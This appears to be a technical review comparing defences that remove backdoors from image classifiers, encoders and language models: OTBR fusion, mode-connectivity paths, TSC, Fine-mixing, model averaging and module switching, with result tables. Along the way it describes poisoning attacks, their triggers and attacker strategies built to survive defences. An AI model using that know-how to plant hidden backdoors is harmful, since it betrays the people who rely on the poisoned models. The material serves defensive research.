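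These results weaken the main experiment's comparison between the two methods, because all 16 of its cases used PreAct-ResNet18. After CLP, BadNets had an ASR of 77.5% on PreAct-ResNet18 but only 9.0% on ResNet18, which fits Lin and colleagues' earlier suspicion that CLP works poorly with the order of operations in PreAct-ResNet18. OTBR's results also varied between the networks, with the repair of a BadNets backdoor lowering accuracy by 1.2 points on PreAct-ResNet18 and 7.1 on ResNet18.

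Lin and colleagues also tested OTBR on BadNets backdoors planted with fewer poisoned images.

| Poisoning ratio | CIFAR-10: ACC drop | CIFAR-10: ASR before, after | Tiny ImageNet: ACC drop | Tiny ImageNet: ASR before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.21 | 95.03, 1.08 | 2.10 | 100.00, 0.00 |
| 5% | 3.39 | 88.74, 0.28 | 3.32 | 99.85, 0.00 |
| 1% | 3.65 | 74.73, 0.17 | 8.86 | 95.01, 0.01 |
| 0.5% | 2.72 | 50.06, 0.18 | 2.42 | 91.26, 1.98 |
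| 0.1% | 2.78 | 1.23, 1.21 | 5.20 | 33.52, 2.24 |

ASR stayed below 2.5% throughout. This is somewhat surprising, because the authors' earlier defence, NWC, was less effective at low poisoning ratios even though it used clean images. The strongest evidence is from Tiny ImageNet at a 0.5% poisoning ratio, where the attack still succeeded 91% of the time before OTBR and 2% after. But the test covers only BadNets, whose small fixed patch may be easier to isolate than a trigger spread over the whole image.

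The 0.1% row for CIFAR-10 gives a rough idea of how much OTBR lowers accuracy when there is nothing to remove. The attack had barely worked, with an ASR of 1.2% both before and after the repair, yet accuracy still fell by 2.8 points. Applying OTBR to every downloaded network as a precaution would probably reduce the accuracy of the harmless ones by a similar amount.

### Repeat runs and untested conditions

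The accuracy drop on Tiny ImageNet is 3.3 points at a 5% poisoning ratio, 8.9 at 1% and 2.4 at 0.5%. The ratio doesn't obviously explain this pattern. Chance is a plausible cause, because both training a network and generating OTBR's noise involve random choices. The test sets are large enough to measure a given network well. With 9,000 triggered images, an ASR of 10% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. But Lin and colleagues report one figure per case, with no spread across repeated runs, so it is unknown how much the scores would change for another network trained in the same way.

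The way a backdoored network was trained can greatly affect how well other defences work. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to measure the drawbacks of backdoor defences, compared two sets of BadNets networks with the same architecture, trigger and target label. One set followed BackdoorBench's training recipe, and the other used fewer passes through the data and a higher learning rate. The same fine-tuning defence left an average ASR of 1.5% across eleven networks in the first set and 36.9% across eight in the second. For NAD, the averages were 1.4% and 48%. Matching the learning rate alone did not close the gap, and the cause remains unclear. OTBR's published results all use the benchmark's default attack settings, so they don't show whether a different training recipe would make the backdoor harder to remove.

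Competing defenses' scores also change between papers. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) almost reverses some results. It reports an ASR of 14.0% for Fine-Pruning against Blended and 99.9% for RNP against Trojan, compared with 99.3% and 3.6% in OTBR's main experiment. By contrast, *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* and *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) give identical CIFAR-10 figures, to two decimal places, for NAD and i-BAU against BadNets, Blended and WaNet. These matches suggest shared benchmark runs, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

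That 2025 comparison does not include OTBR but includes TSBD, the earlier NWC defence by Lin and colleagues. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, TSBD ended with an accuracy of 29.2% and an ASR of 91.4%, far worse than Lin and colleagues had found. It did well against Trojan in the same comparison, with an accuracy of 90.1% and an ASR of 3.6%, so the BadNets figures may reflect a failed run or unsuitable settings. They are still a reason to want another group to test OTBR with its own code and networks.

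Lin and colleagues did not test OTBR against an attack designed to defeat it, as Liu and colleagues did with their own pruning rule. OTBR depends on backdoor neurons changing a lot when the network unlearns noise, and an attacker who controls training could try to weaken that link. Lin and colleagues also did not test transformers or images larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

No other group seems to have published a rerun of the 16 cases. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OTBR and five other defences against their own new attack, mainly on ImageNet's larger images, and concluded that the attack resists standard defences. This attack works differently from the seven in the original experiment, so the result is evidence about how far OTBR generalises but does not verify the original scores.

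## What does a trained path between models add?

Optimal-transport fusion (OTBR, 2024) combines two models by formula, without training the result. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) joined two backdoored models with a curve through weight space and trained the curve on clean images. Each point on the curve is a network, and many of these networks kept most of the original models' accuracy but lost the backdoor. The method often fails when the defender has only one backdoored model. A later method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), fixes most of those failures, but it needs clean data and far more computation than OTBR.

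### Bending the line

The 2020 method, which later papers call mode connectivity repair (MCR), starts with two trained models of the same design, whose weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$. It joins them with a quadratic Bézier curve:

$$\phi_\theta(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2w_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The curve starts at the first model when *t* = 0 and ends at the second when *t* = 1. In between, a third set of weights, θ, pulls it away from the straight line. At *t* = 0.1 the network's weights are 81% first model, 18% θ and 1% second model. At *t* = 0.4 the shares are 36%, 48% and 16%.

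Training changes only θ and leaves both ends fixed. It minimises the average loss on clean images over the whole curve:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\phi_\theta(t))\big].$$

At each step, the defender picks a random *t*, builds the network at that point on the curve, runs it on some clean images and adjusts θ to lower the loss. After training, the defender keeps only the network at one chosen point.

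Writing θ as the midpoint of the two models plus a correction $\tilde\theta$ shows how this relates to plain fusion:

$$\phi_\theta(t)=(1-t)\,w_1+t\,w_2+2t(1-t)\,\tilde\theta.$$

The first two terms are plain fusion with a balance coefficient of *t*. A trained path adds a correction learned from clean images. This correction is zero at both ends of the path and has its greatest weight in the middle.

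Lin and colleagues say that OTBR is, to their knowledge, the first work to apply optimal transport and model fusion to backdoor defence. The claim seems wrong for model fusion alone, since every point on an MCR curve is a weighted combination of models' weights. It may still hold for optimal transport, or for fusion without data.

### The 2020 experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained two VGG networks on the same CIFAR-10 images, with a BadNets trigger on 10% of them. The attack succeeded on at least 98% of triggered images in both networks. They then trained several paths between the two networks, each with a different number of clean images, and took the network at *t* = 0.1 on each path. Each cell below gives clean accuracy (ACC), then attack success rate (ASR).

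| Clean images | Path, *t* = 0.1 | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88%, 1.1% | 84%, 1.5% | 88%, 43% |
| 1,000 | 83%, 0.8% | 82%, 0.9% | 85%, 49% |
| 500 | 80%, 1.5% | 78%, 0.5% | 83%, 81% |
| 250 | 77%, 3.3% | 74%, 1.9% | 82%, 79% |
| 50 | 63%, 2.5% | 46%, 2.8% | 81%, 82% |

The pruning results are weak evidence about backdoor pruning, because the rule used was designed to save computation and removes the filters that matter least to the network's output. Fine-tuning is a stronger alternative to the path, since it removed this backdoor about as well. The path was at most 4 points more accurate than fine-tuning, except when there was very little clean data.

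The path had a clearer advantage on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with a residual network. With 250 clean images, both methods reached 89% accuracy, but the attack succeeded 63% of the time after fine-tuning and 4.3% of the time on the path. On CIFAR-10, also with a residual network and 250 images, the result was mixed. The attack succeeded less often on the path than after fine-tuning (2.3% against 20%), but accuracy was also lower (77% against 83%).

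Surprisingly, a mixture of two backdoored models can have no backdoor. Simply disturbing the weights doesn't achieve this. Zhao and colleagues added random noise to one of the backdoored models 1,000 times, with noise on the scale of the difference between the two models, and the resulting models tended to have low accuracy and a high attack success rate.

### Which point to take

The defender has to choose *t* without knowing the ASR. Clean accuracy is a poor guide because it is usually lowest near the middle of the curve and highest near the ends, where the backdoor is. Zhao and colleagues reported results at *t* = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.7, depending on the network and dataset, but gave no rule for choosing *t*.

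With the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the choice of point on the path hardly affected the backdoor, because most networks between *t* = 0.1 and 0.9 resisted the attack. The choice mattered more when the attacker expected the defence and trained a whole path on poisoned data, so that every network along it had the backdoor, then released only the two ends. When the defender trained a new path between those ends on clean images, the safe stretch shrank to roughly 0.25 to 0.75, so a defender who had settled on 0.1 from the earlier experiments might have kept the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues chose the network at *t* = 0.27, which had an accuracy of 90% and an ASR of 3.8% with 2,500 clean images.

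### Starting from one model

Few defenders have two versions of a suspect network. For those with only one, Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy on clean images and training a path between the original and the copy. They fine-tuned the copy on 2,000 images for 100 epochs (passes through the data).

Their own example is weak evidence for this version. With a path trained on 250 images, the trigger had stopped working by *t* = 0.25, but the network there was less accurate than the fine-tuned copy at the other end. The trigger had no effect on that copy either, so the defender would have done better to use it without training a path.

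If fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor, both ends of the path still have it, and so may every network in between, as in the SSBA example from Peng and colleagues. This is probably because the path is trained for low loss on clean images. When fine-tuning has barely changed the copy, the straight line between it and the original already has low loss on those images. The correction $\tilde\theta$ therefore stays close to zero, and the path is nearly the same as plain fusion of two backdoored models.

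Separately trained models usually lie in different loss basins, so the straight line between them passes through networks that work badly. Training a curve between them then has to rebuild much of the network in the middle, using only clean images. This would explain why two separately trained backdoored models made better endpoints than one model and its close copy.

The later tests give some support for this. Peng and colleagues ran MCR on a VGG network with a BadNets backdoor, and the ASR afterwards was 55%, compared with the 1.1% that Zhao and colleagues reported for two separately trained VGG networks. The comparison is loose, because the two groups used different versions of VGG, different poisoning ratios and different points on the curve.

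### Permuting the copy

TSC, which Peng and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, uses permutation symmetry to give a defender who has one model a second endpoint in a distant basin. It reorders the neurons in a copy of the model to move the copy as far as possible from the original, the opposite of neuron alignment, which brings two networks as close together as possible.

1. TSC copies the backdoored model and reorders each layer of the copy. Let $x_{i,l}$ be the outputs of layer *l* on clean image *i*. The reordering $P'_l$ is the one that moves those outputs furthest from their old positions:

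$$P'_l=\arg\max_{P}\sum_i\big\|x_{i,l}-P\,x_{i,l}\big\|^2.$$

   It reorders the next layer's weights to match, so the copy still gives the same answer to every input, triggered ones included.

2. It trains a Bézier curve between the original and the copy on clean images and takes the network at *t* = 0.4.

3. It reorders that network's neurons to match the original's as closely as possible.

4. It trains another curve, from the original to the realigned network, and again takes the point at *t* = 0.4.

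5. It fine-tunes the result for five epochs and repeats the whole procedure with the result in place of the original. The default for classifiers is three rounds.

On the straight line between the two-neuron network that computes *f*(*x*) = *x* and the same network with its neurons swapped, the output at *t* = 0.4 is (1 − 0.8)²*x* = 0.04*x*, a 96% loss of signal. In a backdoored network, mixing reordered neurons this way would damage both the clean task and the backdoor. Training the curve on clean images then repairs the clean task, but no training example reinforces the response to the trigger.

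The repair in step 2 is incomplete because the distant endpoint also raises the loss on clean images. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to recover that accuracy by aligning the chosen network with the original and searching between them for a point that is more accurate but still resists the trigger. One round did not remove enough of the SSBA backdoor, but each repetition lowered ASR further.

TSC's curves seem to carry over a great deal of what the original network had learned, so TSC is probably not just wrecking the network and training a new one on the clean images. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, TSC ended at around 90% accuracy, whereas networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on the same number reached only 42% to 58%. The architectures and training settings differed, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

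### What the theorem bounds

Peng and colleagues support TSC with a theorem about two curves that start at the same network, A. One ends at network B and the other at network C. All three networks are close to optimal on the images in question, and the theorem makes these further assumptions:

- The activation function and the loss have finite Lipschitz constants, so neither can magnify a change without limit.
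- In every layer, C's outputs are at least as far from A's as B's are.
- B and C have weights of equal overall size in each layer, and so do the corrections that training adds to the two curves.

Under these conditions, the average loss along the curve to B has an upper bound $U_{A,B}$, the average loss along the curve to C has an upper bound $U_{A,C}$, and

$$U_{A,B}\le U_{A,C}.$$

The proof follows an image $x_0$ through the network and limits how far each layer's output can drift from its value at the end of the curve. For the curve from A to B, the first layer's output $x_1(t)$ satisfies

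$$\|x_1(t)-x_1(0)\|\le t\,M_1+2t(1-t)\,\|\tilde W_1\|\,\|x_0\|,$$

where $M_1$ is the distance between A's and B's first-layer outputs and $\tilde W_1$ is the first layer of the correction. A more distant endpoint has a larger $M_1$ and therefore a looser limit. The equal-size assumption keeps the other term the same for both curves. The proof repeats the argument layer by layer up to the loss.

Most of the theorem's assumptions fit TSC's first stage. Reordering doesn't change the size of the weights. An unpermuted copy is at distance zero from the original, so the permuted copy is at least as far away on any images, including triggered ones. The two corrections may differ in size, but the permuted copy probably needs the larger one, which would loosen its limit further. A bigger gap is that the theorem covers simple layered networks, while most experiments used residual networks with batch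 normalisation.

But the theorem only gives upper bounds on the loss, and a higher bound doesn't force the loss up. If the average loss on triggered images were 0.1 on both curves, with upper bounds of 2 and 5, the theorem would hold and the backdoor would be intact. The bound also rises for clean images, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why TSC needs its second stage. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the loss to rise more on triggered images than on clean ones. That difference has to come from training on clean images alone, and only the experiments can show its size.

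### Results on image classifiers

Peng and colleagues tested TSC against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and ImageNet100, which has 100 ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels. They gave every defence 5% of the training images. For a fair comparison, they took MCR's network at *t* = 0.4 too.

The table shows their results averaged over six of the seven attacks that recur in fusion experiments (they did not test Trojan). Each cell gives ACC, then ASR. The poisoning ratio is 5% for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 1% for ImageNet100. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network toward flat regions of the loss, and SAU searches for image changes that fool the network and trains it to unlearn them.

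| Dataset | No defence | MCR | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7, 92.8 | 92.9, 68.7 | 93.0, 7.9 | 90.9, 2.8 | 89.7, 4.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.1, 96.1 | 98.4, 54.2 | 98.7, 5.2 | 81.1, 0.8 | 98.3, 3.0 |
| ImageNet100 | 82.4, 92.1 | 84.9, 81.4 | 83.4, 42.0 | 71.8, 5.0 | 78.2, 3.0 |

MCR preserved accuracy on all three datasets but left most attacks working. Its average on CIFAR-10 obscures large differences between attacks. ASR fell to 7.6% for BadNets and 20.8% for WaNet, but stayed above 90% for Blended, LF, SSBA and Input-aware. This fits the idea that a path within one basin changes the model little, so MCR looks effective where fine-tuning the copy happens to remove the backdoor and otherwise returns a model close to the original.

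TSC is much better than MCR at removing backdoors, but it isn't the best defence in the table on CIFAR-10, where SAU had higher accuracy and a lower ASR than TSC against five of the six attacks. However, SAU sometimes ruins the network. Its accuracy was 6.3% on GTSRB after an SSBA attack and 65.4% on CIFAR-10 with 1% BadNets poisoning. FT-SAM kept more accuracy than TSC everywhere but failed against most of these attacks on ImageNet100.

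Like OTBR, TSC stands out mainly for its consistency. Peng and colleagues counted a defence as successful if it brought ASR below 15%, and TSC did so for every attack, dataset and poisoning ratio they tried. They set no limit on lost accuracy, and TSC does worst on that measure. Under the Blended attack on ImageNet100, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 75.9%. In networks that never had a backdoor, TSC lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on GTSRB and 2.9 on ImageNet100.

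Backdoors planted with fewer poisoned images were generally harder to remove. At higher poisoning ratios, one or two rounds of TSC were often enough, while the lowest ratios needed all three. TSC also worked against attacks designed to survive fine-tuning, several of which defeated FT-SAM.

The choice of *t* is more systematic here than in the MCR experiments, but it still relied on ASR measurements that a defender would not have. Peng and colleagues tried different values of *t* and numbers of rounds on CIFAR-10, against attacks that also appear in their main results. Moving *t* towards 0.5 or adding rounds removed more of the backdoor but also lowered accuracy more. They chose 0.4 and three rounds, then used the same settings for GTSRB and ImageNet100. The good results on those two datasets are therefore better evidence for the settings than the CIFAR-10 results are.

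They also tested an attacker who knows about TSC. The attacker permutes a copy of the backdoored model, trains a curve between the original and the copy on clean and poisoned images, updating the endpoints too, and then releases one endpoint. TSC still reduced ASR to below 10% in every test. The defender's curve, trained only on clean images, followed a different path through weight space from the one the attacker had prepared. However, this attacker prepared for only one curve, whereas TSC trains two in every round, so an attack that anticipated the realignment and the later rounds would be a harder test.

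### Encoders trained without labels

Most backdoor repairs need labelled images because they work by lowering or raising a classification loss, but a path can be trained with whatever loss produced the original model. Peng and colleagues used this to repair encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for another system to use. SimCLR trains an encoder without labels, by teaching it to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. A backdoored encoder can pass its backdoor on to every classifier built on it.

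The table shows results for BadEncoder, an attack that makes an encoder give triggered images the features of the target class. SSL-Cleanse, a defence made for backdoored encoders, tries to reconstruct the trigger and then unlearn it. The downstream tasks are STL10 (everyday objects), GTSRB and SVHN. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR.

| Encoder trained on | Task | No defence | MCR | SSL-Cleanse | TSC |
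|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 76.7, 99.7 | 74.9, 7.9 | 70.5, 2.4 | 71.1, 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.1, 98.8 | 75.5, 0.5 | 75.5, 1.2 | 77.6, 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 63.1, 98.7 | 57.4, 65.6 | 61.0, 8.0 | 64.1, 10.3 |
| ImageNet | STL10 | 94.9, 99.0 | 90.2, 2.1 | 88.7, 1.7 | 87.0, 3.1 |
| ImageNet | GTSRB | 75.9, 99.8 | 72.4, 0.1 | 67.6, 1.8 | 69.5, 6.5 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 72.6, 99.2 | 71.3, 34.2 | 68.0, 8.0 | 66.4, 3.6 |

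MCR does far better here than on classifiers. It removed the backdoor in four of the six cases, and with the ImageNet encoder it beat TSC on both scores for STL10 and GTSRB. It failed only on SVHN, where TSC and SSL-Cleanse both worked. Those two methods had similar scores overall. Against CTRL, an attack that only poisons the encoder's training images, MCR usually left much of the backdoor in place, while TSC and SSL-Cleanse again removed most of it.

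The results for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, are more one-sided. In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names, without further training. The table gives zero-shot ACC, then ASR. VOC 2007 is another set of everyday photographs.

| Task | No defence | MCR | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 94.1, 99.9 | 91.5, 99.9 | 90.3, 0.9 |
| Food101 | 67.7, 100.0 | 66.5, 99.6 | 61.7, 0.3 |
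| VOC 2007 | 71.2, 99.9 | 70.1, 99.1 | 75.1, 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.0, 99.4 | 62.5, 99.1 | 41.6, 1.3 |
| GTSRB | 29.9, 99.4 | 24.7, 99.3 | 17.2, 2.0 |

TSC nearly eliminated the backdoor, on which MCR had no effect, but it also lowered CLIP's accuracy by 28 points on CIFAR-10 and by 13 on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images. These drops appear only in the paper's appendix. Peng and colleagues suspect that the repair data caused them. CLIP's training set is not public, so they trained the curves on MS-COCO, about 120,000 captioned photographs. These look much more like the pictures in VOC 2007, where accuracy rose, than like those in CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. A model as general as CLIP seems to lose accuracy on kinds of images that the repair data leaves out, so a defender would need clean data as varied as the model's intended uses.

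### The price compared with data-free fusion

Peng and colleagues tested TSC and Lin and colleagues tested OTBR under nearly the same conditions. Both groups used PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, and six of their attacks were the same. Averaged over those six, TSC lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and left an ASR of 3.6%, while OTBR lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and left an ASR of 5.5%. Each group trained its own backdoored networks, so small differences mean little. The largest gap was under WaNet, where TSC ended at 92.0% accuracy and 1.0% ASR, compared with 88.1% and 10.9% for OTBR. Under Blended, OTBR was better on both measures, with 92.0% accuracy and 1.6% ASR, compared with 90.3% and 8.8% for TSC.

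TSC's modest lead depends on 2,500 clean images and a lot of training. By default, it trains six curves for 200 epochs each, which takes about 3 million image presentations. That is about 60% of the 5 million that Peng and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 networks (100 epochs on 50,000 images). MCR trains a single curve, which takes about 10% of the original training. OTBR uses 5,120 noise images once each and finished in about three seconds.

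A defender also needs to know roughly how the original model was trained, since the curves use the same kind of loss, but this is usually easy to find out for a published model. The need for clean data is harder to meet, and there is no obvious way to remove it. OTBR can use noise because it only needs to identify which neurons change most during unlearning. TSC moves the network to a region where it works badly, then relies on real images to restore its accuracy. A defender with no data can therefore use OTBR but not TSC. A defender with a few thousand clean images can use either, or try SAU or FT-SAM, which on CIFAR-10 did about as well as TSC or better against most of the attacks.

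## Can the partner be another model instead of a pruned copy?

A defender can also fuse a backdoored model with one that somebody else trained. This is mainly an option for language models, because most of them start from the same few public checkpoints. A company pretrains a general model on a huge body of text and publishes its weights, and other people fine-tune it for one task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually stay close to it, so their neurons still correspond and the defender can average their weights without aligning them first. Averaging several such models can suppress a backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, even if all of them are backdoored, as long as their backdoors differ.

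### What averaging does to fine-tuning

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the pretrained weights, τ = θ − θ₀. If an attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, τ = *c* + *b*, where *c* is the change that clean data would have produced and *b* is whatever the poisoned examples added.

The pretrained model's own task vector is zero. Fusing it with a backdoored model, with balance coefficient λ for the pretrained partner, gives

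$$\lambda\theta_0+(1-\lambda)(\theta_0+c+b)=\theta_0+(1-\lambda)(c+b).$$

This weakens the backdoor and the task equally. Averaging *n* models fine-tuned for the same task has a different result. If they all learned the same *c* but have different backdoor components $b_k$, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\theta_0+c+b_k)=\theta_0+c+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}b_k.$$

The task keeps its full strength, and each backdoor component shrinks to 1/*n*. This case is idealised because real models never learn exactly the same *c*, but it shows why fusing with a pretrained partner requires further training afterwards and why fusing with several fine-tuned partners may not.

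### Mixing in the pretrained weights

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, were early to use a public checkpoint in this way. They assumed that the official weights of BERT, a language model released by Google, were clean. Their method picks some of the backdoored model's weights at random and resets them to their pretrained values:

$$w_{\text{mix}}=m\odot w_{\text{backdoored}}+(1-m)\odot w_{\text{pretrained}},$$

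where each entry of *m* is 0 or 1. Pruning is the same formula without the second term. In one test, the best results came from keeping only about 20% of the backdoored weights. The defender then fine-tunes the mixed model on a few clean sentences, 64 by default.

Some attacks on text hide the backdoor in a rare word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. The 64 sentences used for fine-tuning are unlikely to contain that word, so fine-tuning may leave its embedding unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reset the embeddings of the 200 words that had changed most relative to how common they are.

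They tested seven attacks on each of three sets of reviews. The last column shows the accuracy of pretrained BERT fine-tuned on the same 64 sentences, without using the backdoored model.

| Reviews | ACC: backdoored | ACC: Fine-mixing | ASR: Fine-mixing | ACC: BERT and 64 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film) | 91.7 | 89.5 | 16.6 | 76.1 |
| IMDB (film) | 93.3 | 91.6 | 17.9 | 69.5 |
| Amazon (products) | 95.5 | 93.6 | 12.0 | 82.6 |

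The ASR was 100% before the repair. The mixed model was 11 to 22 points more accurate than BERT trained on the 64 sentences alone, so the backdoored model evidently contributed a lot of useful knowledge. Without the final fine-tuning, mixing removed the backdoor but seriously reduced accuracy, which is consistent with the first formula.

The method was less reliable on tasks that compare two sentences. When the trigger was a whole sentence, up to 89% of attacks still succeeded after a repair with 64 examples. With 512 examples, the ASR fell to 38% on one task and 22% on the other, but accuracy was about 10 points below the original's. In one of these cases, Zhang and colleagues varied the proportions of the mix and the ASR stayed above 70% throughout, so no choice of proportions would have solved the problem.

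### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, dropped the fine-tuning step and averaged complete models. Their method needs no data. In the main experiment, they averaged six BERT models trained for the same task, five with different backdoors and one clean. The backdoors had these triggers:

- BadNet, here adapted to text, inserts rare letter strings.
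- InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence.
- Syntactic rewrites the input to fit an unusual sentence structure.
- LWS replaces words with synonyms.
- BITE works in several words that the poisoned data ties to the target label.

The table averages the results over the five attacks. OLID contains tweets labelled as offensive or not, AG News contains news stories labelled with one of four topics, and QNLI contains pairs of questions and sentences labelled by whether the sentence answers the question.

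| Dataset | ACC: backdoored | ACC: merged | ASR: backdoored | ASR: merged | ASR: clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 |
| OLID | 83.5 | 84.5 | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 |
| AG News | 94.4 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| QNLI | 89.5 | 88.9 | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 |

Arora and colleagues report an average reduction in ASR of about 75%, but the figures in the table work out to 73%, a drop from 95.4% to 25.7%. Accuracy fell on only one dataset, by 0.6 points.

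The merged model's ASR of 50.5% on OLID is only about 8 points above the clean model's 42.4%. With only two classes, every mistake on a triggered input counts as a successful attack, and some of these triggers change the sentence enough to cause mistakes in any model. Averaged over the four datasets, the clean models had an ASR of 19.6%. The backdoored models exceeded that by 76 points and the merged models by 6, so merging removed about 92% of the excess.

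The results were similar for larger models. Arora and colleagues also merged versions of RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, and of Llama 2 and Mistral, two openly available models with 7 billion weights each. On SST-2, the average ASR after merging was 19% for RoBERTa-large and 17% for both Llama 2 and Mistral. On QNLI, it was between 13% and 19% for the three models. For Llama 2 and Mistral, they used LoRA, which trains only small additions to some of the weights, so the models were nearly identical before merging. They don't report clean accuracy for these merges.

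The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the number of partners. Arora and colleagues merged an SST-2 model containing a BadNets backdoor with clean models trained on other sets of reviews. With one partner, the ASR was between 78% and 99.5%, depending on the partner. With three, it fell to 13.1%, and accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 92.5% for the backdoored model alone. Halving a BadNets backdoor was also not enough in plain fusion with a pruned copy.

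### When every partner is compromised

Arora and colleagues also left out the clean model. The table shows the ASR on SST-2 for each attack.

| Models averaged | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoored model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| The backdoored model and one clean model | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| All five backdoored models | 17.3 | 4.0 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 48.6 |
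| All five and one clean model | 12.7 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 47.5 |
| One clean model alone | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 |

Four compromised partners worked better than one clean partner. This fits the second formula, in which each backdoor component keeps a fifth of its strength with five models and half with two.

These results are also the most useful to a defender, because someone who already has a trustworthy model for the same task has little reason to merge it with a suspect one. In another of Arora and colleagues' tests, a backdoored text generator produced the attacker's chosen string for 98.5% of triggered prompts, and merging it with a clean model reduced this to 2%. But the clean model alone scored higher than the merged one on all four general benchmarks, by more than 6 points on one, so the defender would have been better off using the clean model.

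A defender who merges a backdoored model with another untrusted model may replace one backdoor with two weaker ones. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) averaged a BadNet model with an LWS model in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*. The merged model still gave the target label to 74% of inputs with the BadNet trigger and 50% of inputs with the LWS trigger.

Averaging works much less well if the partners share a backdoor. Li and colleagues averaged four models, two with one backdoor and two with another, and got the same ASRs as with one model of each kind, because each backdoor was still in half of the models.

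### Switching modules instead of averaging

Li and colleagues propose module switching, a different way to combine a small number of models. Each layer of a transformer contains six large blocks of weights, or modules, and the method takes each module whole from one of the models. They reason that a backdoor depends on a chain of modules and that two separately backdoored models rarely use the same chain, so replacing some modules in each chain should disable both backdoors.

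Li and colleagues analyse a network with two layers and no activation function. If fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, the output is

$$(W_2+\Delta W_2)(W_1+\Delta W_1)x\approx W_2W_1x+W_2\Delta W_1x+\Delta W_2W_1x.$$

They drop the product of the two changes because it is small. They then sum the distances from the averaged model's output to the outputs of the two originals, and compute the same sum for each of the two possible switched models. They prove that the averaged model's sum is never larger than the mean of the switched models' sums.

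The theorem only weakly supports the method. Suppose a trigger adds 5 points to the target label's score through the change in the first layer and 1 point through the change in the second, and the partner does not respond to it. The trigger then adds 3 points in the average of the two models, and 5 and 1 in the two switched models. All three have the same total distance from the originals, 6, so the theorem holds, but the switched model with 1 point is much safer than the average and the one with 5 is more dangerous. The theorem also applies to clean inputs, where distance from the originals is undesirable.

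The term that Li and colleagues drop, $\Delta W_2\Delta W_1$, is a better argument for switching. It describes a second layer that has learned to respond to a signal created by the first, which is the kind of chain they want to break. Averaging with a clean partner that has the original pretrained weights leaves a quarter of this term, while switching either layer removes it. If a backdoor depends heavily on such chains, switching should work better than the simplified analysis suggests.

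In a real network, the defender must first choose which modules to take from each model. Li and colleagues use an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the best arrangements found so far. It penalises arrangements that connect modules from the same model and rewards variety and equal use of both models. The search uses only the network's structure, so a defender can run it once (it took 2.6 hours) and reuse the result.

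Swapping the two models' roles in the chosen arrangement produces a second candidate. To choose between the two candidates, the defender generates an artificial input for each class, identifies the most suspicious-looking class, and keeps the candidate whose responses to clean examples least resemble that class's artificial input. This takes 20 to 50 clean examples per class.

Li and colleagues tested this on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large. The table shows the average ASR over the two backdoors in each merge.

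| Backdoors in the two models | Plain averaging | Switching: chosen candidate | Switching: rejected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, InsertSent | 31.9 | 22.0 | 31.2 |
| BadNet, LWS | 62.2 | 40.4 | 72.4 |
| BadNet, Syntactic | 46.5 | 34.1 | 48.5 |
| InsertSent, LWS | 29.2 | 25.8 | 30.3 |
| InsertSent, Syntactic | 20.5 | 19.4 | 19.2 |
| LWS, Syntactic | 51.1 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Mean | 40.2 | 32.4 | 41.9 |

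In the first row, plain averaging was the best of the three rival merging methods, with an ASR of 31.9%. Switching lowered this to 22.0%, almost entirely because of the BadNet trigger. Over all six pairs, the drop was smaller, from 40.2% to 32.4%, and accuracy was about 96% either way. The two candidates averaged 37.2%, so about 5 of the 8 points came from choosing the right one and only 3 from switching itself.

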